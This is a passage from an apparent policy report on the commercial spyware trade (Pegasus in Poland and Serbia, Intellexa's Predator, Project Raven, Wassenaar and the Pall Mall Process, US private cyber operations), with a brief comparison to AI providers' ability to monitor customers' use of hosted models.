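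### Poland: who could see the data

PiS lost power in December 2023, and prosecutors began investigating the Pegasus programme in spring 2024. They allege that the former government used it against 578 people between 2017 and 2022. In February 2026 they charged two former heads of security agencies with approving the system despite knowing of its legal shortcomings, and both deny wrongdoing (Notes from Poland, *Poland charges former security chiefs over use of Pegasus spyware*, 2026). In June they charged one serving and two former CBA officers with abuse of power and false certification, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Zarzuty dla trzech osób z CBA ws. Pegasusa* (2026).

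*Pegasus scandal in Poland* (Monroy, 2026) reports that by 1 December the prosecutors counted nine suspects, 44 people with the legal status of victims and 236 witnesses. A parliamentary committee sent the prosecutors eleven further notifications of suspected crimes. Two days later, *Polonya'da Pegasus soruşturmasında Ziobro ve Swieczkowski'ye suçlama bekleniyor* (Anadolu Ajansı, 2026) reported that charges were also expected against the former justice minister Zbigniew Ziobro and Bogdan Święczkowski, the suspended president of the Constitutional Tribunal. Ziobro has gone to the United States, and Poland has asked for his extradition.

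The technical findings matter more than the charges for the question of control. In October 2026 prosecutors published conclusions from experts at the Internal Security Agency, Poland's domestic intelligence service. *Spyware manufacturer had access to data harvested by former Polish government* (Smalley, 2026) reports the experts' conclusion that NSO had exclusive control of the server module that infected phones. They also found that the CBA lacked the passwords to many administrator accounts, so it could not check how the system sent and stored data. That data left Poland through an anonymising network of servers abroad. While delivering updates over a remote connection, NSO had full access to the system and could change its software and settings, even during surveillance.

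The experts did not establish that NSO had looked at any of the material. Prosecutors said the company had "technical access", but that they could not say whether it had obtained material from any particular operation. Prime Minister Donald Tusk said in October that it was beyond doubt that NSO works with Israeli intelligence, and wrote on 2 December that the owner of Pegasus had "full access" to what the former government collected, which included his lawyer's conversations. He published no evidence that anyone at NSO or in Israel had read the material. The justice minister, Waldemar Żurek, confirmed the technical finding in parliament but did not say whether NSO had used its access.

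NSO did not answer reporters' questions about either statement, and it has not withdrawn its 2024 denial. A former head of Poland's anti-corruption service also insists that no Israeli party had access to the data, according to The Yeshiva World's *PEGASUS CONTROVERSY* (2026). Tusk has reasons to press the case, since he is a political rival of PiS and was a target of the surveillance, and the security agency answers to his government. But outside evidence supports the agency's main technical claim. Amnesty International told Starks that NSO's internal documents show the company running the delivery and relay servers and monitoring customers' systems. John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab told Smalley that material from the WhatsApp case also supports the Polish claims. NSO therefore probably could have seen Polish data, but whether it did is unknown.

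Israel approved the sale. Nine years later, in an odd outcome for a licensing system, the government that succeeded the buyer is investigating how the tool was used, because an election gave it control of the files.

### Serbia: findings from 2025 and 2026

Serbia has had no such change. Large protests began there in November 2024, after a railway station canopy collapsed and killed 16 people. In early 2025, Amnesty International's *Serbia* (2025) reported that someone had sent Pegasus links to two investigative journalists. One did not click the link, and Amnesty found no sign of infection on her phone.

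The attacks that researchers found in 2026 needed no click. Citizen Lab's *Pegasus Spyware Infection of Serbian Pro-Democracy Student Activist* (2026) describes how an attacker used a flaw in Apple's iMessage to infect a student protester's iPhone between December 2025 and January 2026. Citizen Lab worked with the SHARE Foundation, a Serbian digital rights group. On 19 October, six days before the parliamentary election, Citizen Lab announced that it had also found Pegasus on the phone of Vladan Đokić, the rector of the University of Belgrade, who had refused to help break up the student blockades. Rade Bajić, a prosecutor who had investigated a property deal linked to Donald Trump's son-in-law, had received a warning from Apple in August, and Citizen Lab was still examining his phone.

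By then, the SHARE Foundation had counted at least 15 people targeted in 2026 with advanced spyware of any kind (Smalley, 2026, *Two more Serbian opposition figures targeted with spyware, researchers say*). An earlier tally of 14 included 11 people known only from Apple's warnings (EDRi, *14 students and opposition politicians targeted by spyware in Serbia*), and at least one phone carried NoviSpy, a different program that works on Android. Apple's warnings are reliable signs of an attack, but they do not identify the spyware used.

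The operator of Pegasus in Serbia can also only be inferred. CyberScoop notes that investigators can rarely identify the operator, and the Serbian authorities have denied being behind earlier attacks. NSO told Amnesty that it sells only to "vetted government end-users", which would make the operator a government. Amnesty believes a Serbian state body is responsible, citing infection sites with Serbian-language names and a consistent method over several years, and the choice of targets fits that view.

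If Amnesty is right, Israel's 2021 controls failed here in one of two ways. Either the defence ministry allowed a sale to a country missing from the reported list of 37, or an older customer still received the updates Pegasus needs to work. In both cases, someone kept the service running after Amnesty had published its findings on the journalists. Apple did more to stop the attacks, because its security updates have since neutralised the spyware found on the student's phone, according to Citizen Lab researcher Bill Marczak, quoted by ThePrint.

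### What the vendor's connection controls

Israel used licences to decide who could buy Pegasus and to set conditions on its use. Enforcing those conditions requires knowing what customers do with the spyware, and NSO says it does not know. The ministry therefore depends on journalists, researchers and phone makers to discover abuse, often years later.

The vendor's technical connection could fill that gap. It let NSO disconnect ten customers, and the Saudi system stopped working without it in 2020. But the connection that carries updates also gives the vendor a way into the customer's system, so a government that buys foreign spyware may expose its secret investigations to the seller and potentially to the seller's government. Vendors therefore have a commercial reason to promise that they do not see what customers do, but a vendor that keeps this promise cannot police misuse.

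A company that hosts an AI model is in a similar position but has more control over its customers. It can end a customer's use at once by closing the account, whereas a Pegasus system that has been cut off may keep running until the next security update. The company can normally read what customers ask and what the model answers, and many providers openly search those records for misuse. This lessens the contradiction NSO faces between policing its customers and promising not to look at what they do. The problem returns when business or government customers negotiate for providers to keep no records, as some do.

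The comparison is weaker for customers. NSO deals with a few dozen government agencies, and the defence ministry has approved each one individually. A hosted model may have millions of users, some hidden behind a contractor's or reseller's account.

Misuse of AI is also harder for outsiders to detect. Pegasus leaves traces on a victim's phone, where Apple or Citizen Lab can find them. Someone who receives a fraudulent message or is hacked usually cannot tell whether the attacker used a model, let alone which one, so the misuse may be visible only in the provider's records.

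The Polish findings also give foreign governments a reason to distrust hosted systems and to ask for a copy of the model on machines they control. That would protect their secrets from the provider, but it would also prevent the provider from seeing or stopping misuse. Pegasus becomes less effective without its maker's updates, whereas model weights on a customer's own computers would keep working after the developer or its government withdrew permission.

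## Intellexa: spyware sold from several countries at once

Israel could withhold or restore access to Pegasus through NSO Group's export licences. No single government had that control over Intellexa, the group of companies behind a rival phone spyware called Predator. Its founder, Tal Dilian, a former commander in Israeli military intelligence, built the business out of companies in Cyprus, North Macedonia, Hungary, Greece and Ireland, and each country's officials had authority over only part of it.

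Like Pegasus, Predator gives its operator access to a phone's contents, camera and microphone (Rijtano 2026, *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware*). In the Greek cases, the operators texted their targets a link that infected the phone when tapped.

### The companies and the people behind them

Predator came from Cytrox, which Rotem Farkash and Abraham Rubinstein founded in North Macedonia in 2017. *Mythical Beasts and Where to Find Them* (Roberts, Herr and colleagues, 2024), a study for the American think tank the Atlantic Council, dates the Intellexa group to 2018, when it formed around Dilian. The group combined Cytrox with his Cypriot company WiSpear, which intercepted Wi-Fi signals at long range, and Senpai, which analysed data from infected phones. A government could therefore buy phone hacking, Wi-Fi interception and data analysis from one seller.

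Operating from Cyprus soon became difficult. In 2019 Dilian showed a Forbes journalist a van full of surveillance equipment there. The police opened an investigation, and WiSpear later paid a fine. Intellexa S.A., in Athens, joined the group in 2020. The table lists the main companies, with roles drawn from US Treasury statements and from Roberts and colleagues.

| Company | Country | Part in the business | US measures by the end of 2024 |
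|---|---|---|---|
| Cytrox AD | North Macedonia | Development of Predator | Entity List 2023, sanctions 2024 |
| Cytrox Holdings | Hungary | Earlier development of Predator | Entity List 2023, sanctions 2024 |
| Intellexa S.A. | Greece | Software development and exports | Entity List 2023, sanctions 2024 |
| Intellexa Limited | Ireland | Resale, holding of assets | Entity List 2023, sanctions 2024 |
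| Thalestris | Ireland | Distribution rights to Predator, group finances | Sanctions 2024 |
| Aliada Group | British Virgin Islands | Payments for the group | Sanctions 2024 |
| Passitora (formerly WiSpear) | Cyprus | Wi-Fi interception | None |
| Senpai | Israel | Analysis of data from infected phones | None |

People other than Dilian owned or managed some of the companies involved. The Treasury identified Andrea Gambazzi as the beneficial owner of Thalestris and Intellexa Limited, meaning the person who ultimately profits from them. It said that Felix Bitzios owned a company the group had used to supply Predator to a foreign government. Sara Hamou, Dilian's ex-wife and business partner, managed companies for the group and rented its Athens offices. The Treasury described her as a specialist in moving companies offshore.

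### How Predator reached phones in Greece

The Greek delivery is the best documented, because journalists, regulators and a criminal court have all examined it. Cytrox developed the spyware, called Predator, and Intellexa sold it from Athens. EDRi's *Predatorgate* identifies the buyer as Krikel, a Greek security company linked to the businessman Yiannis Lavranos. Amnesty International's *Greece* (2026) says only that Predator was allegedly procured through his company. Somebody then used Predator against journalists, ministers, military officers and Nikos Androulakis, who leads the opposition party PASOK. Greece's data protection authority counted 87 targets.

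The last link is disputed. EYP, the Greek intelligence service, also had more than two dozen of the 87 under conventional wiretaps, which is strong circumstantial evidence that the same people chose both sets of targets. The government has always denied buying or using Predator, and in July 2024 the Supreme Court cleared the intelligence services and political officials of wrongdoing.

Dilian's own statements have since cast doubt on that finding. In July 2026 Zacharias Kesses, a lawyer for the victims, asked the Supreme Court prosecutor's office to reopen the case, citing a filing in an Israeli court. *Predator Spyware Case Reopening Sought After Founder's Israeli Court Admission* (Carassava, 2026) describes the filing as an admission that Dilian sold Predator to the Greek authorities. PASOK's statement, quoted in Skai.gr's *ΠΑΣΟΚ* (2026), says only that he implied he had sold it to the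 state and had no part in any use of it. Dilian has an interest in that version because it shifts blame from the seller to the customer.

Kesses made further claims in November, according to Dnews' *Ζαχαρίας Κεσσές «NB Daily»: «Μην κάνεις μήνυση και εδώ είμαστε»* (2026). He says Intellexa staff left digital traces in a classified document on cooperation between two secret services, and that a company vehicle entered one of EYP's most secret sites. A senior EYP officer has filed a complaint accusing Dilian and three associates of espionage, according to a Dutch-language blog on Greece (Parakalo's *Makers Predator-spyware aangeklaagd voor spionage*, 2026). If the complaint is correct, EYP was the company's victim and not its customer. No court has yet tested Kesses's claims or the complaint.

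In 2022 the Greek government acknowledged that it had licensed Intellexa to export its Predator spyware to Madagascar. A European Parliament inquiry concluded that the government had also facilitated an export to Sudan, where the Rapid Support Forces abused the spyware, as Roberts and colleagues recount. Washington accused Wagner of arming the same militia.

### The conviction of four executives

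On 26 February 2026 a misdemeanour court in Athens convicted Dilian, Hamou, Bitzios and Lavranos of illegal access to computer systems, violating personal data and breaching the secrecy of communications. It sentenced each of them to 126 years and eight months, but Greek law caps time served for misdemeanours at eight years, according to Human Rights Watch's *Greek Court Finds Spyware Executives Guilty* (2026). The court suspended the sentences, so the four remain free until the appeals end. It also sent the file back to prosecutors to investigate more serious offences, including espionage, according to Kiprinform's *Greek court convicts Intellexa founder and three others* (2026).

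In July, eight victims sued Intellexa S.A. and people they link to it for €1 million each, according to The Straits Times' *Greek wiretapping victims sue spyware firm Intellexa for damages* (2026). When Rijtano reviewed the case on 11 November, the sentences were still suspended and nobody had identified who ordered the surveillance.

Rijtano calls it the first criminal conviction of its kind in Europe. It applied to the people behind the companies, whatever the companies were called. But it came about five years after the attacks, and it depended on the victims, the sellers and the buyer all being within reach of a Greek court. Someone targeted with Predator by a foreign government would have found it much harder to bring the same case.

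### American sanctions and their partial reversal

The United States acted earlier and against more of the group. BIS put four of the companies on the Entity List in July 2023. In March 2024 the Treasury sanctioned Dilian, Hamou and five companies, the first American sanctions on a spyware vendor. The sanctions freeze assets and also apply to any company at least half owned by sanctioned people, even if it isn't listed. Roberts and colleagues counted five related companies that the Treasury had left out, four of which they place in Israel. In September 2024 the Treasury added five more people, including Bitzios and Gambazzi, and the Aliada Group.

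On 30 December 2025 the Treasury removed Hamou, Gambazzi and a former Intellexa manager, Merom Harpaz, from its sanctions list, but kept Dilian and Bitzios on it. An official told Reuters that the three had petitioned for removal and had each shown that they had taken steps to separate themselves from Intellexa. Eight weeks later the Athens court convicted Hamou. The two decisions do not strictly conflict, since the court judged what she did in 2020 and 2021 and the Treasury judged her ties in 2025. But the Treasury published no evidence of the separation, and outsiders can hardly check it because Intellexa uses nominees and holding companies.

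Predator remained in use despite the sanctions. The security company Recorded Future saw activity on Predator's servers fall after researchers' reports and the first sanctions, but it found new servers by September 2024 and signs of a customer in Mozambique in 2025. In December 2025, Google attributed to Intellexa 15 of the roughly 70 zero-days that Google's researchers had found in use since 2021. The same month, Amnesty International published a leaked training video that appeared to show Intellexa staff connecting remotely to customers' live systems. If so, Intellexa could still cut customers off, much as NSO could.

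### Counting the market

Most of what the public knows about the spyware trade comes from a few unusually well-exposed firms such as Intellexa. The Atlantic Council's Mythical Beasts project tries to correct for this. Roberts and colleagues began with the vendors that Amnesty International, Citizen Lab, the Carnegie Endowment and the press had exposed most often. They then searched company registers for each vendor's subsidiaries, investors and suppliers, and required at least two public sources for every entry. The 2024 edition covers 435 entities in 42 countries between 1992 and 2023. Only 49 are vendors, while 179 are individuals and 95 are investors.

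A search that starts from known abusers will find companies connected to them but miss firms that nobody has exposed. Israel accounts for nearly 44 percent of the entries. According to the paper, its share was even larger in early versions because the best-reported vendors were Israeli. These figures describe the sample and cannot be used to estimate the size of the market.

The September 2025 edition of *Mythical Beasts* (Graham, Roberts and Bansal, 2025) extends the data to 2024 and raises the total to 561 entities in 46 countries. The number of American investors rose from 11 to 31, the most of any country. In early 2025, after the data end, the American firm Integrity Partners invested in the Israeli vendor Candiru, which had been on the Entity List since 2021. The listing did not forbid the investment.

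Graham and colleagues conclude that the market is growing, and Panagiotopoulos (2026), in *Policymakers Ignore Spyware Middlemen Driving Global Proliferation*, writes that the spread of spyware has "skyrocketed", but the data support a weaker claim. Of the 130 entities that Graham and colleagues added, 43 were founded in 2024 and only four were vendors, which means much of the increase comes from finding older companies late. They also counted a company as active in 2024 if they found no evidence that it had closed, a method that could easily miss a decline.

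### Brokers and resellers

The 2025 edition also found ten companies that had resold Pegasus in Mexico, some under contracts that hid both the product and NSO's name. The first edition had missed these companies, although they had operated since at least 2011. In March 2026, *Mythical Beasts* (Roberts, Graham and Renwick-Archibold, 2026) followed up with a study of intermediaries. It used anonymous interviews with people from hacking companies, security researchers and brokers, because few documents on the subject are available apart from leaked ones.

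The study distinguishes brokers from resellers. A broker buys a single component, usually a flaw or an exploit, and sells it to a vendor, a government or another broker. A reseller sells a finished product, sometimes under a new name, and adds training, technical support or adaptation to local conditions. Policies that work against a one-person broker may do little about a reseller with offices and contracts.

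Interviewees said that each broker in a chain adds 10 to 15 percent to the price, so an exploit that starts at $1 million costs between about $1.33 million and $1.52 million after three brokers. Resellers can add much more. The Polish company MATIC added nearly $1.5 million when it sold Pegasus to Poland's anti-corruption bureau. According to the paper, such mark-ups make the best tools too expensive for some smaller states, so intermediaries slightly restrict the trade while also extending it.

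They extend it mainly by making sales that a vendor could not make directly. Bangladesh forbids trade with Israel, yet in 2018 it acquired Israeli surveillance technology through resellers in Hungary and Thailand. In 2021 Passitora, a Cypriot company linked to Intellexa, sold goods to Toru Group, a Swiss company operating from the British Virgin Islands, and the goods went on to Bangladesh. The study describes them only as surveillance technology, so this sale may not have included Predator. Officials at either end could see little of the deal, because the Cypriot seller's customer was another company and the Bangladeshi buyer's supplier was not Israeli on paper.

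Vendors also lose track of their products. Memento Labs, the Italian company formerly called Hacking Team, said in 2025 that a client had misused an outdated version of its spyware. An honest vendor with several resellers may not know who has old copies.

### Jurisdiction hopping

Selling through a foreign middleman works even better when the vendor sets up the middleman itself. In jurisdiction hopping, a business places companies in several countries so that its sales, staff or money fall under whichever country's law suits it. Roberts and colleagues found vendors with a presence in as many as 14 jurisdictions.

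QuaDream, a small Israeli vendor founded in 2016 by two former NSO employees and a former military official, is a simple example. Its spyware, Reign, broke into iPhones. In 2017 QuaDream set up InReach Technologies in Cyprus, solely to promote its products, according to a court filing. The aim was to get round European export rules, according to the 2026 study. A Cypriot company can also offer European customers an EU address, and buyers that would rather not deal openly with an Israeli firm can sign a contract with a Cypriot one.

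The arrangement became public because the two companies fell out in 2020 and sued each other. Citizen Lab later used the Cypriot court papers in its research. After Citizen Lab exposed Reign in April 2023, QuaDream was reportedly closing, though it was still on the Israeli register a year later.

Controls on named firms lag behind this kind of business because officials must gather evidence against a company before listing it, while its owners can register another in days. Candiru changed its name four times in nine years, and the average company name in the 2024 data lasted 4.5 years. The people behind the companies change less often than the names. Founders of vendors and suppliers had been involved in an average of 2.2 companies each, and QuaDream's founders had learned the trade at NSO. A licence refusal or an Entity List entry applies to the company, so its engineers, contacts and customers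 remain available to a successor.

Under the Treasury's ownership rule, sanctions on a founder also apply to new companies the founder owns. This works only if someone can find out who owns each company, and Graham and colleagues found that company registers in Israel, the United Arab Emirates and the British Virgin Islands provide little or no ownership information. The use of foreign companies is also not limited to spyware, since Chinese firms have used foreign subsidiaries to obtain American AI services.

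### The Wassenaar controls on intrusion software

The main international attempt to license this trade, whichever country it moves to, is the Wassenaar Arrangement, a 1996 agreement under which 42 states keep common lists of arms and dual-use goods. It is not legally binding, and each member decides how to write the lists into its own law and whether to grant each licence.

In December 2013 the members added a control on intrusion software, which they defined as software that evades monitoring tools or defeats a device's protections to take or change data, or to make the device run someone else's instructions. The control covers the systems and programs that create, deliver or command intrusion software, and the technical knowledge needed to develop it, but not the intrusion software itself. Predator's control servers would therefore be covered, but a traveller who carried an infected phone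 across a border would not be exporting a controlled item.

Greece, Hungary and Ireland are members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, but Israel, China, Cyprus and North Macedonia, which also matter to the trade, are not. Israel uses the Wassenaar lists in its own licensing, and Cyprus applies the controls only because EU law requires it to. Greece's membership did not prevent exports of Predator, which its government licensed.

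Security researchers objected as soon as BIS proposed an American version in May 2015. A researcher who finds a flaw in a foreign company's product normally sends the company a technical explanation, often with a working exploit as proof. Under the proposed wording, that could have counted as exporting technology for developing intrusion software. Discussing the flaw with a foreign colleague in the same office could also have counted as an export, because of the deemed export rule. BIS received more than 260 comments, nearly all critical, and did not adopt the rule.

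The United States went back to the other members, who changed the text in December 2017. Technical exchanges for reporting flaws or responding to attacks no longer need a licence, and the software control now mainly covers tools for commanding intrusion software. BIS brought the revised control into American law only in October 2021, nearly eight years after the original decision.

### The Pall Mall Process

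In February 2024, Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process, in which governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups try to agree on how states should buy, use and sell commercial hacking tools. It produced a code of practice for states in April 2025. More than 20 governments supported the code, including Greece and Hungary, where Intellexa had set up companies. Israel and India, two of the three countries with the most entries in the 2024 data, had not joined the founding declaration.

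The code is voluntary. It recommends that governments set legal limits on their own use of such tools, license exports, check vendors before buying from them, and consider penalties for irresponsible vendors, while leaving room for legitimate security research. It has no inspectors, and a government that ignores it faces only criticism.

Roberts and colleagues (2026) credit the code with mentioning intermediaries at all, but note that it groups resellers, distributors, brokers and system integrators under one heading, with little detail on what each does. They want governments to make any broker or reseller that bids for hacking contracts disclose its suppliers, subcontractors, investors and owners. This would help a government that wants to know where its tools come from, but would be less useful in a case like Mexico's, where public agencies signed the misleading contracts.

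### What the rules have done to sales

Nobody has published evidence that the Wassenaar controls or the Pall Mall Process reduced total sales of spyware. Governments and vendors keep sales figures secret, and the Atlantic Council counts companies, not contracts. In 2023, ten years after the Wassenaar decision, British intelligence estimated that at least 80 countries had bought commercial spyware, but there is no comparable earlier figure to show a trend.

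The best evidence that export licensing can hurt a vendor comes from Germany. Munich prosecutors investigated the spyware company FinFisher for supplying Turkey without the licence that European law had required since the Wassenaar change took effect. They searched its offices in 2020 and seized its accounts, and the company went into insolvency in 2022. In 2023 they charged four former managers. Italy had taken the milder step of revoking Hacking Team's general export licence in 2016. That company struggled but survived, and a new owner renamed it Memento Labs in 2019.

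These cases ended or weakened two firms that had each stayed largely in one country, where prosecutors or officials were willing to act. Their customers could still turn to Intellexa or NSO, so the effect on the whole market may have been small. The Pall Mall code has been in force for less than two years and has not led to a comparable case. Sophie in 't Veld, who led the European Parliament's spyware inquiry, told Rijtano that governments now feel "safe, untouchable", because they have seen that neither abuse nor illegal exports bring consequences. She is a campaigner on the subject, but events in Greece give her claim some support, since a court there has convicted the sellers but no officials.

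## Project Raven: American hackers hired by the United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates built a state hacking unit using skills that former American intelligence and military staff had learned in their earlier jobs, much as QuaDream's founders used what they had learned at NSO to start their own company. The Americans worked on a project called Raven, first for an American contractor with an export licence and from 2016 for an Emirati company without one.

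### From a licensed contractor to an Emirati company

In 2009 the United Arab Emirates hired CyberPoint, a contractor in Baltimore, to help the country set up its own version of the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service. *Prosecuting Project Raven* (Van Grack and Folio, 2021) recounts the history, partly from a Reuters investigation. CyberPoint obtained a technical assistance agreement from the State Department, a form of arms-export approval that covers continuing services. The agreement allowed the company to help the Emirates collect information from communications systems inside and outside the country for the "protection of UAE sovereignty".

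The licence conditions appear in the Justice Department's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021) with three members of the team. In the 2014 version of the licence, the company and the Emirati government promised not to target American citizens, permanent residents or companies, or anyone in the United States. They also needed the State Department's permission to pass services or data to third parties, and a US agency's approval before releasing material on breaking into computers. The US government had thus approved American help with foreign surveillance while protecting Americans from it, but the published conditions contain no similar protection for foreign journalists or dissidents.

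CyberPoint staffed Raven with more than a dozen former American intelligence operatives. Nine former members told Reuters that recruits were first told the work was defensive, then learned in a second briefing that they would be breaking into other people's systems.

In late 2015 the Emirates began moving the work to DarkMatter, a local competitor that did not have enough hacking expertise to do it. DarkMatter offered CyberPoint's managers more money to join it. Three of them, Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke, started there in January 2016, in the same building and at the same terminals. For two months they worked beside staff who were still with CyberPoint, and they kept using information that the licence did not allow DarkMatter to have. Some of their former colleagues protested.

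CyberPoint had told the three men, in writing and in person, that its licence would not cover them at DarkMatter and that they would need their own. Neither they nor DarkMatter applied for one.

### Karma and its targets

DarkMatter's team built Karma, its best-known tool, around an exploit bought from American companies. In May 2016 Baier paid about $750,000 for the zero-click exploit, which worked through the messaging service on phones that Reuters identified as iPhones. As delivered, it was of little use for spying because it set off a visible notification, collected no data and might have been traceable to the sender. The team fixed these problems, combined the exploit with other malicious software and added a simple control screen.

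A software update in September 2016 made Karma less effective. The next month Baier bought a package with a more advanced exploit from another American company for more than $1.3 million. Karma 2, built with that exploit, worked in 90 to 95 percent of attempts until another update in August 2017, and both versions still worked on phones that had not been updated. The three men admitted that their staff had carried out thousands of operations with the two systems. Updates could weaken each exploit, but the team still had the skill to turn a new one into a working system.

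Christopher Bing and Joel Schectman of Reuters made the project widely known in January 2019. Their main named source, the former NSA analyst Lori Stroud, said she had found in 2017 that Americans were among DarkMatter's targets. Reuters identified other targets, including the Emirati human rights activist Ahmed Mansoor, the Yemeni Nobel laureate Tawakkol Karman and the emir of Qatar.

Unlawful targeting may have begun before the change of employer. Van Grack and Folio note that at least one former member said the project hacked an activist and a foreign government while CyberPoint still ran it, and also collected emails from several Americans, including Michelle Obama, then the first lady. If that account is right, the licence failed to protect even Americans before DarkMatter took over.

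### How arms-export law applied to the men's work

The American arms list includes electronic systems and software specially designed for intelligence purposes that collect or exploit information from the electromagnetic spectrum, which includes the radio signals phones use. In August 2019 the State Department advised the FBI that both versions of Karma were such systems and therefore legally "defense articles", so prosecutors did not need to show that anyone had shipped a weapon.

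Karma was on the arms list, so the three Americans provided a defence service when they helped DarkMatter and the Emirati agencies, which were foreign, to design, modify and operate it. Americans who provide such a service must have a licence or work for a company that has one. CyberPoint's licence stopped covering the men when they left the company, although their work hardly changed.

This rule matters most when the parts of a system are lightly controlled. The seller of the second exploit told Baier that it was "EAR99", the label for items that fall under the Commerce Department's rules but are on no control list and usually need no licence. If the seller was right, the exploit could probably have been sold to most commercial customers abroad without a licence. Turning it into a spying system still required the State Department's approval.

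A criminal case also requires proof that the accused knew the conduct was unlawful. CyberPoint's warnings supplied strong evidence of that.

### The 2021 agreement

In September 2021, the Justice Department charged the three men with conspiring to break arms-export rules and conspiring to commit computer fraud and access device fraud, which covers the use of stolen passwords and login tokens. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors would drop the charges after three years if the men kept to its terms. The department described the deal as the first of its kind, SecurityWeek reported.

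Baier agreed to pay $750,000, Adams $600,000 and Gericke $335,000, or $1,685,000 in all. These sums equal the minimum each man admitted to earning from the work after American income tax, so the penalties may have done no more than take back their gains.

The limits on their later work were stricter:

- They had to leave any job connected with Emirati security agencies within 60 days, and may never take one again.
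- They gave up their American security clearances for good.
- For three years they needed the department's approval for any job that involved hacking, including teaching it, and could not provide defence services at all.

The State Department added a three-year ban, which ran until August 2025, on any activity under the arms-export rules (*U.S. Department of State Concludes Settlements of Alleged Export Violations*, 2022).

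Van Grack, a former national security prosecutor, and Folio call the outcome extraordinarily lenient and attribute it to the earlier period when the work was licensed. The men could have argued that they believed they were continuing work that had been lawful at CyberPoint. Many other Americans had done similar things at both companies without facing charges, which made it harder to justify charging only three. A poorly monitored licence can therefore weaken a later prosecution by making forbidden work look normal.

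They also expected the department to be less forgiving next time. They reported that a senior official had used the case to illustrate a new interest in transfers of "human knowledge".

### What the defence-service rule missed

The State Department's 2019 opinion concerned Karma and Karma 2. The team also sent deceptive emails, guessed passwords and logged in to accounts with stolen credentials, but the men did not admit that this work was a defence service. If a foreign agency's tools are not on the arms list, an American who helps to use them, choose targets or analyse the results may not need a licence. The law firm ArentFox Schiff calls help to foreign intelligence "a murky area" under the present definition of a defence service.

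In July 2024, the State Department published a proposal in the Federal Register to add intelligence help to the arms list when it goes to a foreign government, a foreign force or their agents, even if no defence article is involved. The proposal also named "disabling" and "degradation" of defence articles, to make clear that the rules cover sabotage by hacking. Two years later, the department had not adopted the proposal.

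Another limit is that the duty to obtain this licence falls on Americans, while DarkMatter recruited around the world. Gericke stopped being a US citizen in February 2017, more than a year before he left the hacking unit, but he still accepted the agreement.

### The limits on former intelligence staff

Congress more directly restricted the job itself. Since 2014, some former intelligence employees had only been required to report certain foreign work. A March 2022 law added a waiting period, and an amendment that December added a permanent ban for some countries. Under the U.S. Code, a person who has held a designated sensitive position in an American intelligence agency may not do security, military or intelligence work for any foreign government for 30 months after leaving it, and may never do such work for China, Russia, North Korea, Iran, Cuba or Syria.

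The rules cover contractors and seconded soldiers as well as employees, and they extend to work for companies that a foreign government controls or largely finances. People must also report such jobs when they accept them and every year afterwards. Breaking the rules can mean up to five years in prison. ODNI's *Requirements for Certain Employment Activities by Former Intelligence Community Employees*, a directive from the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies, sets out how the agencies should apply the rules.

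Congress has since made exceptions easier to get. In January 2024, according to the text on FindLaw, only the Director of National Intelligence could lift the permanent ban, and only if refusing would do grave damage to American intelligence operations. Since December 2024, the head of the person's former agency has been able to lift it after finding that doing so will not harm national security.

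The law would have done less about Raven than its history suggests. It would not have covered Gericke, who had never worked in intelligence. Adams had been at CyberPoint since 2010 and Baier since 2012, so a 30-month wait would have ended before either joined DarkMatter, and the Emirates is not one of the six banned countries. The law could have kept Adams and Baier off the project at the start, since CyberPoint's work served a foreign government, or at least forced them to report each year what they were doing. Former staff, activists and journalists exposed Raven.

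### Private hackers for the American government

The US government has meanwhile decided to hire private hackers for its own operations. In its cyber strategy of March 2026, the administration promised to "unleash the private sector" against hostile networks. Officials played down the idea of "cyber letters of marque", named after the old licences for private warships, according to WilmerHale's *Trump Administration Signals Greater Private Role in Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026).

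Supporters argue that criminals abroad attack Americans faster than the government can respond, and that companies already have the people and tools to help. *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that companies have long supplied the government with offensive tools and access under contract. On that view, the change is in the scale and openness of this work.

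In April, Ronald Deibert, the director of Citizen Lab, opposed letting private companies carry out cyberattacks for governments. *The Perils of Privatized Cyberwarfare* (Deibert, 2026) argues that military commanders must notify Congress of offensive operations, while company executives have no such duty and could cite trade secrets if Congress asked questions. Companies' secrets can also leak. Hackers published the internal files of Hacking Team in 2015, and a 2024 breach exposed the operations of iSoon, a contractor to China's security ministry. A company with several government customers may learn one customer's secrets while serving another. Deibert adds that companies would stockpile software flaws instead of reporting them, and that their attacks could provoke retaliation against their staff or escalate into conflict between states. He cites DarkMatter as an example of what governments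 already outsource.

On 12 August 2026, President Trump issued a memorandum, *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (White House, 2026). A coordination centre in the Homeland Security Task Force will run the programme under two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security, according to the fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (White House, 2026).

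SC Media's *Trump allows private companies to conduct cyber operations against criminals* (2026) lists the main terms. Companies may spy on foreign criminal groups and disrupt or destroy their systems, but may not target groups directly linked to foreign governments. Operations must not kill or seriously injure anyone or amount to an armed attack. Companies must pass vetting, prove their technical ability every year and put up $1 million, which they forfeit if they break the contract.

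They need approval for every operation and may act only on the government's behalf and under its supervision, according to the legal alert *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled Crime*. A critic quoted by Defense One (2026) still calls this privateering.

These terms address some of Deibert's objections. Excluding state-linked groups lowers the risk of escalation, although investigators often struggle to tell criminals from a state's proxies. Government approval of each operation gives officials more control than the State Department had over Raven. But none of the terms SC Media lists prevents a company from working for other governments, and $1 million is less than DarkMatter paid for one package of exploits. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Expanding Cyber Capabilities Against Transnational Crime* also asks who pays when an operation damages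 a bystander's systems, and how foreign law will treat the hackers. Detailed eligibility standards were due in mid-October, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *White House Authorizes Private Sector to Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations*.

The programme will also train more people in skills that foreign governments want. The law on former intelligence staff covers contractors only if they held a designated position in an intelligence agency. A law enforcement task force runs the programme, so the law may not cover some of its company hackers. They would still need a licence to help a foreign government with tools on the arms list.

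### AI staff who leave for foreign employers

Experienced AI researchers also move between countries, mostly through ordinary job changes. Wu Yonghui left Google in 2025 to lead AI research at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. In December 2025 the Chinese company Tencent made Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, its chief AI scientist. There is no public count of such moves, and even less is known about engineers who leave defence AI companies.

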